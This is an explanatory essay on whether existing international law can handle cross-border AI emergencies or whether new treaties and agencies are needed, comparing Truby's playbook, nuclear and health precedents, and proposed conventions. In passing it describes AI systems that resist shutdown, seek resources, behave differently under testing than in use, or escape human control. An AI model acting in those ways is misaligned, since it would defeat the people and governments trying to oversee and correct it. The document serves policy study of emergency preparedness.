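# Does existing international law suffice for AI emergencies, or are new institutions needed?

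## What an AI emergency is and what the dispute is about

An AI emergency is an extraordinary event that is known or credibly suspected to be caused by artificial intelligence (AI), risks severe harm across borders, and exceeds one country's capacity to cope. Governments would have to decide within hours who warns whom, who declares an emergency, and who may order a company to switch a system off. States already have rules of this kind for epidemics, nuclear accidents, emergency telecommunications and cybercrime, most of which predate the AI systems now in use. The dispute is about whether those rules are enough for AI emergencies. The existing-tools view is that present law suffices once governments agree how and when to use it. The new-institutions view is that AI emergencies need a new treaty, a new agency or both. The extension view, which falls between them, is that states should give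 existing bodies wider mandates and prepare agreements in advance.

### The four elements of the definition

The definition follows *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, a TIME article by Jon Truby of the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore, who defends the existing-tools view. The article describes an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that risks severe cross-border harm and exceeds "any single country's capacity to cope". The development, use or malfunction of AI must have caused the event, or officials must have credible grounds to suspect that it did.

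The allowance for suspicion is probably both the most useful part of this and the hardest to apply. Truby expects the first signs of an AI emergency to look like a generic outage or security failure, with AI's role emerging later or never, so a rule that required proof would be of little use in the first hours. But as banks, hospitals and power companies build AI into more of their software, AI becomes a plausible cause of nearly any large outage. Truby wants governments to agree on criteria for credible suspicion, but doesn't specify the criteria himself. Until governments agree, deciding whether an incident counts as an AI emergency will have to depend mostly on the other elements.

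Capacity is also ambiguous, because "any single country" could mean the country in trouble or every country, including the richest. If it means every country, very little short of a global breakdown would qualify. The looser reading requires only that the affected country cannot manage alone. This is closer to how disaster agencies use the idea, and it seems more workable.

AI incidents are much more common than AI emergencies and include any harmful or unauthorised event involving an AI system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, defines them more narrowly. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) limits the word "incident" to events that actually harm people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and calls a near miss a "hazard". It also defines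 two more severe categories. A "serious incident" includes any death, while an "AI disaster" disrupts a society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. The definition of an AI disaster draws on the disaster definitions of the United Nations and the Red Cross. An AI disaster is close to an AI emergency, but it can be purely local and requires harm that has already happened.

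Other thresholds are based on damage. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which deals with Chinese policy, defines an AI catastrophe by losses on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse. Neither measure shows whether a country needs foreign help. A large country might handle a billion-dollar failure by itself, while a small one could be helpless after a far less costly failure that disabled its ports and payment systems.

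These boundaries determine which events anyone has to report. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), the record of a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries, describes a "moving boundary" in which narrow definitions exclude near misses and early warnings, while broad ones overwhelm officials with unimportant reports. Truby's answer to the excess of reports is that most incidents will never become emergencies. That is surely right, but it helps only if someone can tell early which ones will.

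### Three kinds of case

Misuse is the most familiar kind of AI emergency. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, gives the examples of a small group engineering a pathogen with AI's help, and a coup that combines automated propaganda, faked videos of national leaders and cyberattacks on state systems. A malfunction can also cause an emergency, without anyone intending harm. An AI system that helps run a power grid, a transport network or a financial market could fail and set off further failures across a region. Several major AI providers could also go down at once, along with the banks, hospitals and food distributors that depend on their models.

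The remaining kind is loss of human control. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a situation where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. There is no settled scale for such cases. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades them by severity and persistence, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he recommends investing in resilience immediately, before control is lost, to restrict what the AI could attack.

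The kind of emergency matters legally because it determines whom governments deal with. Misuse has a culprit, whom police can pursue and for whose actions a state may have to answer. A malfunction has an operator, who normally also wants it fixed. When humans lose control of a system, there may be a developer who is willing to obey any order but unable to carry it out. The kinds also overlap. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a cyberattack could start a market panic, or that a breakdown could give attackers an opening. Officials may therefore have to choose a legal channel before they know what kind of event they face.

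### The stages of a response

A full response has six stages: detection, notification, declaration, coordination, containment and recovery. Somani and colleagues group their recommendations under three headings: detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. Their division suits a developer or a single government. Between states, it helps to divide escalation further, because warning a neighbour, declaring an emergency and directing a joint effort are separate legal acts, and different people may have the power to do each.

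*Detection* falls mostly to AI developers, who test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. Somani and colleagues find that outsiders validate little of the testing, that models may operate differently under test than in use, and that anyone can modify an openly published model with little oversight. The Future Society reports that, in practice, incidents become known mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits.

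*Notification* means that a developer informs a government, and that government informs others. A notification duty needs a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that obliges or permits someone to act. Gomez and colleagues built a set of eight criteria for deciding when a national incident needs international handling, and applied it to ten documented incidents and scenarios. Five came out as "escalate", meaning that states would have to coordinate; two as "alert", meaning that sharing information or offering support would be enough; and three as "discard". The designers chose the ten cases themselves, so the results don't prove that the criteria work, but the exercise exposed a fault in existing law. Both SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act mostly require confirmed harm before a company must report. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to run it)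 counts as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows, and by then the best time for a warning has passed. The International Health Regulations require states to report even a single case of smallpox at once. Gomez and colleagues would apply the same rule to stolen weights, AI help with weapons of mass destruction, and a developer's loss of control.

*Declaration* is the formal finding that an event has crossed the threshold. Unlike a warning, which informs other governments, a declaration can unlock emergency powers and money, and it signals to the public that normal procedure no longer applies. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without them, much depends on how an incident is presented. According to the Chatham House paper, framing determines whether people see an isolated failure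 or a threat that calls for exceptional measures. China has made some progress towards setting domestic thresholds. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* notes that Chinese guidelines also set severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response.

*Coordination* means governments divide the work, stay in contact and avoid contradicting one another in public. It depends on contact points, which are named offices that foreign counterparts can reach at any hour. *Containment* means stopping the emergency from spreading by shutting down or slowing a model, patching software, or putting a power station back under manual control. Somani and colleagues consider ordinary cybersecurity measures, such as firewalls and malware detection, essential but possibly insufficient. They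 warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices.

*Recovery* includes restoring society as well as technical systems. Gomez and colleagues judge whether harm is reversible by looking at four layers in turn: whether responders can contain the event, restore control, restore the technical systems, and restore society to its former state. A government could manage the first three and still face a public that no longer trusts its emergency broadcasts.

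Real events will not follow this order. A company may take a model offline long before any government declares an emergency, and a state may warn its neighbours on suspicion alone, before it has a diagnosis. Written plans do not guarantee much either. Participants in The Future Society's meeting thought that many organisations' plans existed only on paper, without the routine drills used in aviation and nuclear power.

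### How international law binds

International law has no general legislature, and a state's obligations come from a few sources. A treaty binds only the states that have consented to it. It can specify exactly who must report what and to whom, but it takes time to negotiate.

Customary law arises where states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required, and it binds even states that have signed no treaty. For AI, the most relevant customary duty is due diligence: a state must take reasonable steps to stop activities under its control from seriously harming other states. The Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, which summarises a second article by Truby, lists due diligence and the prevention of cross-border harm among the principles that support coordinated action. Such custom applies to AI without amendment, but it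 is general and does not specify whom an official must contact or by when.

States can also delegate decisions to an international body by treaty. The Security Council can bind all UN member states under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) can adopt health regulations that bind every member that does not opt out in time. Delegated powers are often narrower than they sound. The head of the WHO can declare an international health emergency, but the recommendations that come with the declaration are not binding.

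Most joint government statements on AI are not binding. *Physical AI* (2026) classifies China's Shanghai Declaration of 2024 and its Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025 as non-binding, and the OECD and UNESCO AI principles are too. Such commitments are still useful. Governments can make them quickly, and if the contacts respond, a shared list of contact points works just as well without a treaty.

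All of this is addressed to states, but companies build and run most of the systems in question. International law reaches companies mostly through national law, so a government that accepts an international duty then has to legislate to make its companies comply. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 bind companies directly. Wilkinson and colleagues estimate that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. A government that promises to warn its neighbours within the hour can therefore reliably keep that promise only if it can make its own companies report. AI safety institutes, the government bodies with the most technical knowledge, test advanced models but have no enforcement powers. The Future Society notes that their access to unreleased models depends on the developers' goodwill.

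### Four degrees of change

Proposals for AI emergencies differ in how much they would alter. It is convenient to sort them into four degrees.

| Degree of change | What governments do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use a rule as it stands | Apply present law to an AI case, with no further agreement | Police forces use their cybercrime contact points against an attack that relies on AI |
| Agree a protocol on its use | Fix triggers, contacts and procedures within existing powers | A UN office draws up a procedure for cross-border AI incidents |
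| Widen an existing body's mandate | Give a body a task or power that it lacked | AI safety institutes gain a formal role in crisis response |
| Create a new body | Found an organisation with its own staff, budget and authority | An international agency for AI emergencies |

"Protocol" here means an agreed procedure, although in treaty law the word often means an additional treaty. A new treaty does not belong to any one row, because states could use one to set a procedure, expand a mandate or create an agency.

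Applying an existing rule unchanged is easiest, but it fails when an event falls outside the rule's subject. Just Security, an American law and policy site, says that regulators in several countries responded within days to sexualised deepfakes produced by the chatbot Grok, but acted separately because no diplomatic channel exists for a rapid joint response to AI harms unless they also fit a category such as cybercrime. A protocol can fill some of that gap. Chatham House points out that organisations can adopt protocols for crises that affect their mandates without waiting for the consensus among states that treaties require. One of its examples is the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, whose crisis arrangements could be extended to financial shocks involving AI. It is debatable whether that would require a wider mandate. The Board needs only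 a procedure if it may already deal with any financial shock, whatever the cause, but it would need a new mandate and probably new staff if it had to start examining AI models.

The same uncertainty affects the whole dispute. Truby rejects "new, complicated institutions" and a "new global super agency", but he wants shared triggers, a severity scale, interoperable reporting systems, a named global co-ordinator and a mechanism anchored in the UN. The triggers and the scale are plainly a protocol. The co-ordinator could be an existing UN official with a wider mandate, or the head of a new secretariat, which most people would call a new institution. So a defender of present law and an advocate of new institutions could sign the same document and disagree about whether it creates a new institution. It is more informative to ask whether a proposal requires fresh consent from states, who pays for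 it, and whether it gives anyone the power to command a government or a company.

Some disagreement remains even when the terms are clear. Just Security blames the uncoordinated response to Grok on missing infrastructure, and explicitly not on a lack of political will. Wilkinson and colleagues think rivalry between the United States and China makes binding coordination nearly impossible at present, and that it may take a crisis to change this. A modest protocol could achieve a great deal if missing infrastructure is the main obstacle. But if the obstacle is rivalry, governments will find it hard to agree on even a protocol once it requires one of them to disclose something it would rather keep secret.

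## The case that existing rules are enough if governments agree how to use them

The fullest public case for the existing-tools view is the article that Truby published in TIME in December 2025. Truby chairs the International Law Association's new committee on AI and technology law, according to the Centre for International Law's *ILA Executive Council approves new ILA Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote the TIME article for general readers, gives each group of treaties a single sentence, and presents it as a preview of research based on disaster law. Set out step by step, his argument is roughly this:

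Premise 1: In past cross-border emergencies, pre-agreed triggers, named co-ordinators and fast channels saved time.

Premise 2: International law already contains examples of all of these.

Premise 3: What governments lack for an AI emergency is agreement on how and when to use them.

Conclusion: Governments should plan and rehearse together, and they don't need a new agency to do it.

Truby's examples are the World Health Organization's power to declare a health emergency, the duty to give rapid notice of a nuclear accident, the agreements that remove legal barriers to emergency satellite equipment, and the round-the-clock contact points of the cybercrime conventions. They show that states have been willing to put such arrangements in writing, but not how well the arrangements worked. Chatham House likewise supports fast channels. It considers back-channels between decision-makers critical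 in any crisis and would rely on existing technical networks.

He also thinks nobody has written a plan for public panic, distrust and failed diplomacy in a fast-moving crisis centred on AI. Infrastructure operators already have manuals for patching servers and restoring networks, while the European Union's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima process aim to prevent harm.

His account of how an emergency begins supports the argument more strongly than he says. If the first signs look like a generic outage, the first responders will be telecoms engineers, police, hospital managers and the international offices they already deal with. A specialised AI agency might not hear of the event until someone suspected AI. Preparing these responders is therefore worthwhile, whatever else governments decide to build.

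### What is in the playbook

Truby starts with common triggers and a basic severity scale, so that officials know when a routine incident becomes an international alert. The scale has to cover events in which officials only suspect that AI is involved. He proposes no levels or figures, but the criteria that Gomez and colleagues tried out on ten cases are an example of what the scale could use. Governments could adopt something similar as guidance, without a treaty.

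A global co-ordinator would then quickly convene governments, with help from technical experts, law enforcement and disaster specialists. This power would allow the co-ordinator to call a meeting, but not to order anyone to shut down a model. Truby does not say who would appoint the co-ordinator or pay for the experts.

Interoperable reporting systems would let countries and companies exchange essential information in minutes instead of days, but they would not ensure that companies report. *The Need for Crisis Preparedness as an Arm of AI Governance*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone with five years' experience in emergency humanitarian response, calls the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor a promising start. But the writer expects voluntary reporting to fall short when disclosure could damage a developer's reputation or expose it to legal risk, and recommends incentives to disclose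 and protection for whistleblowers.

Truby wants communication during the crisis to use authenticated, analogue methods such as radio. He imagines a morning when card payments fail, ambulances drive to the wrong addresses and people no longer trust emergency broadcasts. Radio can work when the internet doesn't, but anyone with a transmitter and a cloned voice could fake a message, so officials would need to agree on codes or call-back procedures beforehand. He would also have governments register trusted senders and prepare alert templates for reaching the public.

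The last element is continuity and containment measures, which might include slowing high-risk AI services or switching critical infrastructure to manual control. The claim that governments "already possess the legal tools" looks weakest here. A government that wants to slow a commercial service needs the power to order its operator to do so, and that power normally comes from national law. Truby himself asks governments to review whether their emergency powers cover AI infrastructure, which concedes that some may not. The humanitarian worker suspects that authority to order a shutdown may not exist, or may be split among several agencies with competing mandates, and worries that authoritarian leaders could exploit broader powers. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) describes a similar problem in the United States. It describes California's SB 53 and New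 York's RAISE Act as tools for ongoing oversight, and finds no proposed legislation for when a crisis hits.

Most of Truby's other national steps are uncontroversial. Each country would name a 24/7 contact point, align its plans for each sector with ordinary incident-management standards, and join exercises that simulate disinformation waves, model failures and outages across sectors. He also wants a faster move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers), which would help against hostile attacks generally. Some governments can build on existing rules. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, China's interim rules of August 2023 require providers of generative models that could sway or mobilise the public to register with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. Although the rules are meant for prevention,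 an emergency office could also use the register to find out whom to contact.

Truby would place the whole system within the United Nations. He argues that an AI emergency would not stay within one alliance, and that a UN mechanism could include more countries, help those without advanced AI capacity, and reduce duplication among rival coalitions. That rivalry has since become more concrete. In July 2026 China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, while the United States was building its own arrangements through executive power and corporate plans, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI While the Decision*. The rivalry makes a common forum more useful, but probably also harder to establish.

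### An AI that has escaped control

In his second TIME article, published in 2026, Truby applies the same approach to a much harder case, a superintelligent AI that humans no longer control. According to the Centre for International Law, he warns that such a system might seek resources, resist shutdown and have anticipated human responses. He asks how negotiations with it might work and who could legitimately speak for humanity. He proposes a UN-backed framework that would define in advance the warning signs, the triggers for a crisis response and the procedures for shutting systems down. All communication with the AI, and the effort to contain it, would be coordinated through one authorised channel.

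The single channel requires much more than the co-ordinator described in the 2025 article, which leaves governments free to act on their own after it has convened them. A single channel works only if other governments, and the company that built the system, do not open their own. A company that believed it could persuade its own model to stop would have a strong reason to try. Truby's fear of fragmented reactions is reasonable, but the principles he cites, such as due diligence and the protection of life, do not give anyone an exclusive right to negotiate.

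A defender of the existing rules could answer that exclusivity can rest on mutual promises. Each state would promise to keep its own agencies and companies out of the talks, and would enforce that at home. This would not require a new organisation, but it would require fresh consent, especially from the few states whose companies might build such a system.

### Allies who start elsewhere

Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* reaches a similar position from general international law. It argues that international law is technology neutral, meaning that most rules govern conduct whatever tool a state uses. It notes that the International Court of Justice applied the ban on the use of force and the law of armed conflict to all weapons, regardless of technology. It also argues that most other rules are general enough to cover AI through interpretation, and that this generality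 helps the law last. A treaty on AI is therefore "not a given". Negotiations would take time and political will, technology could overtake the result, and governments seeking consensus might weaken standards that already apply.

They have in mind the precedent of cyber operations, where UN working groups, expert texts such as the Tallinn Manuals and published statements by individual states have clarified how older rules apply. This precedent is useful for settling what the law means, but less useful for emergencies. A general rule can help a court decide months later whether a state took reasonable care, but an official who suspects that a model is spreading through foreign networks needs a clear threshold for acting and someone to call immediately. The writers are also less opposed to new bodies than Truby is. They admit that enforcement mechanisms are scarce, and suggest that states which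 do create AI institutions could learn from those for climate change and civil aviation.

*ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA*, a September 2026 column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, also disputes that AI exists in a legal vacuum. It lists regional laws, international principles and technical standards that increasingly overlap, and raises the question of whether a customary rule is forming. But most of these instruments concern the ordinary development and use of AI, so a customary rule based on them would probably offer little guidance on emergencies.

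*Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) opposes a global AI regulator for different reasons. Thierer works at the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, and *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock) counts him among libertarian writers who would limit government to enforcing existing laws and helping industry regulate itself. He thinks no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries advance, and his evidence comes mostly from arms control. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and immediately began a massive secret weapons programme. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India, refused to sign the 1997 treaty against landmines. Over 60 countries endorsed a statement on military AI at The Hague in 2023, but only because its drafters avoided sweeping commitments.

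Thierer recommends constant communication instead of a regulator, modelled on the Cold War link between the White House and the Kremlin. He also recommends "soft law", his term for informal rules, norms and agreements. Many organisations would share the work, as they do in running the internet, with committees that coordinate without regulating. He says the UN might be able to create a coordinating body for AI too, and gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization as examples of such bodies. States founded both by treaty, which makes them odd examples for a critic of treaty solutions.

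The arms control record is stronger evidence against bans than against emergency plans. A state that secretly keeps a banned weapon may gain an advantage over those that comply, but a state that shares warnings can expect to receive them, and an early warning of a spreading failure is valuable even from a rival. Thierer, though an ally of Truby's, also differs from him about planning. He expects bureaucracy to give way to "adhocracy", in which people cobble together solutions on the fly, whereas Truby wants governments to plan so that they won't have to improvise.

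Soft law also changes when governments change. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, describes how the Trump administration rescinded earlier executive orders on AI oversight and restructured the US AI Safety Institute, then in June 2026 issued an order creating the first federal review framework for frontier AI models. An emergency plan that relied on one administration's practice could lapse under the next. Treaties are more durable, although states can withdraw from them too.

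The humanitarian worker's post is closest to Truby's argument. It repeats, in almost the same words, his questions about who declares an emergency, who speaks to the public and who keeps channels open, so it is hardly independent support on those points. It mainly adds practical experience. After the poor international response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, humanitarian organisations developed the cluster system, which gives one agency the lead in each sector, such as shelter, health or telecommunications. Each cluster has standard procedures, capacity in place before a crisis, and established relationships with governments.

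This is a better precedent for Truby than some of his treaties, because it shows organisations improving their response by agreeing who does what. But they agreed only after a disaster, and they already had capacity to assign. The writer finds no comparable capacity for diagnosing and containing AI failures, which could spread in minutes, whereas an industrial accident unfolds over hours or days. The writer agrees with most of the playbook but would accept either the UN or "some still to be created institution" as co-ordinator, having seen neutral intermediaries keep emergency channels open across conflict lines in Sudan.

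### Rules that apply and rules to copy

"The tools exist" can mean that existing rules apply to AI emergencies, or that they are good models for new rules. Truby's wording supports both readings. Describing the tools as ones governments "already possess" suggests that governments could use them now, but describing a playbook that "borrows these tools" suggests that the playbook still has to be drafted.

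The duty to notify other states of a nuclear accident might well apply if an AI system caused a release of radiation that could cross a border, because the duty depends more on the release than on the software. But if the same system brought down a continent's payment networks, a government that kept quiet would not have broken any nuclear treaty. States would still have to create a duty to report such failures, and the nuclear treaty could serve only as a model.

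This ambiguity affects how much the existing-tools view rules out. If a model to copy counts as an existing tool, so does the IAEA's founding statute, and governments could use it to design an AI agency. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues along these lines that nuclear technology exposed the limits of national regulation and led to the IAEA, and that AI now needs a dedicated institution too. To resist that conclusion, a defender of present law has to show that at least some of the rules already apply.

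The best reply starts from the duty of due diligence, which does apply to AI. The steps it reasonably requires of a state depend partly on the precautions that states take against comparable dangers. The emergency treaties are evidence of those precautions, which include prompt warnings, fixed thresholds and contacts who can be reached at night. Governments could adopt the playbook as a shared understanding of what their present duty requires, without creating a new one. This argument is better than the TIME article's, but it leaves states considerable freedom. Until a court or consistent practice settles what due diligence requires, a government that warned nobody for two days could claim that it had taken other reasonable steps.

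### Whether the playbook is already an institution

Someone has to apply a severity scale, and between crises someone has to revise it, keep the contact list current, organise exercises and check that incoming reports are genuine. A co-ordinator would probably need a budget and permanent, technically competent staff to do all this.

Truby could reply that he does not reject a small permanent office. His article opposes new institutions "to oversee AI", and overseeing AI in normal times is a different job from convening governments in an emergency. A few officials in an existing UN office would have no licensing or inspection role. That makes his position consistent, but it also means that he disagrees with the new-institutions view partly over how large and powerful a new institution should be.

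The reply is less convincing for emergency powers. Truby says that extraordinary powers must be lawful, proportionate and reviewable, and presents this as a reason to involve the UN. If national governments keep those powers, their own courts can review how they use them, and the UN need only coordinate. But if a UN official may order a company to slow its service, states must first grant that authority and decide who can overrule it. None of the treaties that Truby cites as models lets an international official give orders to a company.

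### Agreement as the remaining step

Truby writes that "we simply need governments to plan in advance", but that understates the difficulty. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, Goldberg says governments may agree that AI poses risks but see those risks very differently, especially between the developed and developing worlds. These differences would directly affect how governments rank incidents on the severity scale. A government that worries most about foreign propaganda would want a wave of faked videos near the top, while one that fears losing control of a model might put the same videos near the bottom.

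Governments could still reasonably try emergency procedures before anything more ambitious. Lee, a law professor at Seoul National University, argues in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* that comprehensive global rules could take years and that emergency safeguards may be the minimum common ground. He is encouraged by the September 2026 agreement between the United States and China to set up an AI hotline. Governments that cannot agree on a severity scale can at least exchange contact details. But without a shared trigger for using the hotline, each government would decide alone whether to send a warning.

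## The case for new treaties and institutions

No international body has the power to inspect an AI developer, verify what a model can do, or order a company to halt a training run (the long computation that produces a model). Some national regulators can do part of this at home, but a government worried about a model in another country can only ask questions. Supporters of a new treaty argue that no response plan can work without these powers. Officials could follow Truby's playbook perfectly and agree within an hour that an incident belongs at the top of the severity scale, but they would still depend on a foreign company's goodwill to learn what had happened.

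General international law does not supply these powers. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) explains that where no treaty applies, a state's duty of due diligence depends on the activity, the science of the time and the state's own capabilities. A state that has met this duty is not responsible for accidents or for the acts of rogue groups. It need only notify the states that may be affected, and Chesterman warns that for catastrophic risks notification may not be enough to avert the harm. A notified state gains no right to act against the source.

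This is a good argument that someone must hold the powers, but not that an international body must. Suppose that the United States could inspect and halt every American developer, that China could do the same to Chinese ones, and that each did so promptly when the other raised a credible alarm. Foreign officials would then have little need for powers of their own. The case for an international body therefore depends on doubts that governments will act against their own leading companies, or that other governments will believe them when they say they have. Those doubts seem reasonable, given how much military and economic advantage governments expect from AI. But the main proposals differ in how fully they address them, and several would leave the power to order a halt with national governments.

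### An agency modelled on the nuclear one

Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has supported a similar idea. The agency would mainly uphold a few "red lines", or outright prohibitions, including one on weapons that operate without meaningful human control and another on AI systems that pose a real risk of becoming uncontrollable or uncontainable. Chesterman thinks existing national institutions can regulate most other uses of AI, and he would leave much of the everyday risk management to industry standards.

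In an emergency, the agency would receive notifications of threatened cross-border harm and coordinate the response, while states would remain the primary actors. It could also gather and share information about "rogue" systems. A further red line would require states to prevent anyone from deploying an AI system that investigators could not trace to an identifiable owner, operator or manufacturer, so that officials would know whom to contact. Chesterman concedes that tracing the systems of people who ignore this rule would be difficult and perhaps impossible.

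These modest emergency functions hardly differ from those of Truby's global co-ordinator, and they do not include ordering a halt. The IAEA also has no enforcement powers of its own and has relied on the Security Council in extreme cases. The new agency would mostly add preparation, since its permanent staff would already know the technology and the people who build it when the first warning arrived. Such an agency need not be expensive. When Chesterman wrote, the IAEA had a budget of about $700 million and some 2,500 staff, making it less than a quarter of the size of Tokyo's fire department.

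Critics object that such an agency would duplicate existing bodies. If a cyberattack relied on AI, police would already have their own contact points, and a second notification line could cause delay or produce conflicting accounts of the event. Chesterman considers giving the work to the UN or its telecommunications agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). He thinks they could be useful forums for agreeing on norms, but expects an operational role to meet the kind of resistance provoked by an earlier proposal for the ITU to administer the internet's address system. That is a fair reason to doubt the ITU, but other existing bodies might not meet the same resistance. The duplication objection is strongest for notification and coordination, which others already do, and much weaker for inspection, because no international inspectorate for AI exists.

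### Where the nuclear comparison breaks

Nuclear inspection works partly because weapons-grade uranium and plutonium are scarce, difficult to make and physically measurable. An inspector can weigh the material, seal its container and return later to check that none is missing. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals for this work, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

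Model weights are a computer file, so a thief can copy them without removing the original, and the copy works just as well. Seals and stocktakes can help an inspector confirm that the weights are still in the developer's data centre, but they cannot show whether copies exist elsewhere.

AI chips are a closer counterpart to uranium. They are expensive and specialised, a few companies make most of them, and training a frontier model takes thousands. Most of the detailed treaty drafts therefore regulate chips or the amount of computation rather than models themselves. With chips, the comparison with uranium works for prevention, but it is much less help in an emergency, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Once a dangerous model has leaked, a government can no longer contain it by watching a few very large data centres.

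The comparison with the IAEA also raises a problem about who gets inspected. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material to make them. The nuclear powers kept their arsenals and promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and according to its official history the agency was "essentially irrelevant" to their arms race. With AI, the systems most likely to escape control are probably those of the leading states. An AI agency that followed the same division would concentrate its inspectors in the countries where they were least needed. Chesterman recognises that managing the privileges of the powerful is one of the hardest parts of designing an institution, and notes that the United States and China are especially wary of letting outside bodies constrain them.

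Finally, neighbouring countries can detect radiation from a nuclear accident whatever the responsible government says, but an uncontrolled AI may leave no comparable trace. Chesterman expects that a state would be reluctant to raise the alarm, particularly if it might never be identified as the source, and recalls that Moscow first responded to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster with silence. This reluctance weakens any system that depends on states reporting themselves, including Truby's. It is also the best reason for inspection, since inspectors might learn of a problem that the government would prefer to hide.

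### A framework convention and the problem of content

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, has proposed a more gradual route. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) suggests a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later protocols. States would first agree on the broad aims of sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks and making legitimate decisions about its future. The most urgent protocol would deal with threats to public safety, including weaponisation and loss of control.

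The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers by risk. Systems with negligible global risk would need no common rules. Those with manageable risk would need a licence, which national authorities could issue under global standards. More dangerous but still tolerable systems could exist only in a joint international laboratory. Nobody could develop a system with unacceptable risk until adequate safeguards existed. Parties would have to cooperate fully with verification. A council would make the main political decisions, and a scientific commission would advise it. An agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and a further mechanism would settle disputes.

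This scheme is mainly for regulation in ordinary times, but its tiers could also be used in an emergency. Since they cover existing models as well as proposed ones, the council could move a model already in use to the top tier after it behaved dangerously. Every party would then have to stop its use at home, because the protocol would forbid states to allow the "development or use" of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. The convention would therefore not need a separate power to order a halt, but it would need a very fast way to reclassify a model, and a scientific commission advising a political council seems unlikely to act that quickly. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also admit that the science of assessing a model's risk is immature. They respond to the charge of duplication by saying that the new arrangements should build on existing bodies where possible.

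In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention may be the most tractable option for AI, but they take seriously the common complaint that such treaties are too vague to change anything. Framework conventions typically contain objectives, broad commitments to take "measures" or "steps", and permanent organs such as a conference of the parties. These commitments are binding even when vague, but many framework conventions have proved ineffective. Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid that would combine a wide scope with specific obligations on matters where states already agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this by setting detailed rules on transport while leaving liability to a later protocol.

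The hybrid suits emergencies better than either of the models it combines. States could put contact points and a duty to warn into the main convention, where they would bind all parties from the start, and leave inspections and halts to a protocol. The warning system would then exist even if the protocol were never adopted.

One binding framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with members well beyond the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. It would help little in most AI emergencies. Villalobos and Maas point out that it makes exceptions for private actors, national security, national defence and activities before a model's release, and that states outside the negotiating group can join only if the parties consent unanimously. Each country can decide how far to apply the convention to private actors. The convention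 might therefore not cover a model that escaped from a company's laboratory during testing, because the company is a private actor and the model had not been released.

One objection to all these plans is that nobody knows what an AI treaty should contain. Governments had a similar problem with the pandemic treaty, which they proposed in 2021 to correct the failures of the response to COVID-19, because they disagreed about what those failures were. Some wanted a fairer supply of vaccines, while others wanted better supply chains, more money for health systems or more attention to diseases that pass from animals to people. The treaty partly addresses each of these, but it leaves states in charge of their own health policies, so no international official can order them to do anything in the next pandemic. A treaty on AI emergencies could easily end up the same, with a clause for each government's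 main concern but no power to stop anything.

Supporters reply that a shared goal matters more than agreed details. Nuclear powers and their rivals disagreed for decades about methods, but their shared wish to avoid nuclear war was enough to produce separate treaties on testing, proliferation and the size of arsenals. On this view, the pandemic treaty failed for lack of a common purpose, but an AI treaty could have a clear one, which is that nobody builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) until there is good reason to think it safe. Negotiators could work out thresholds and inspections later and update them as the technology changed.

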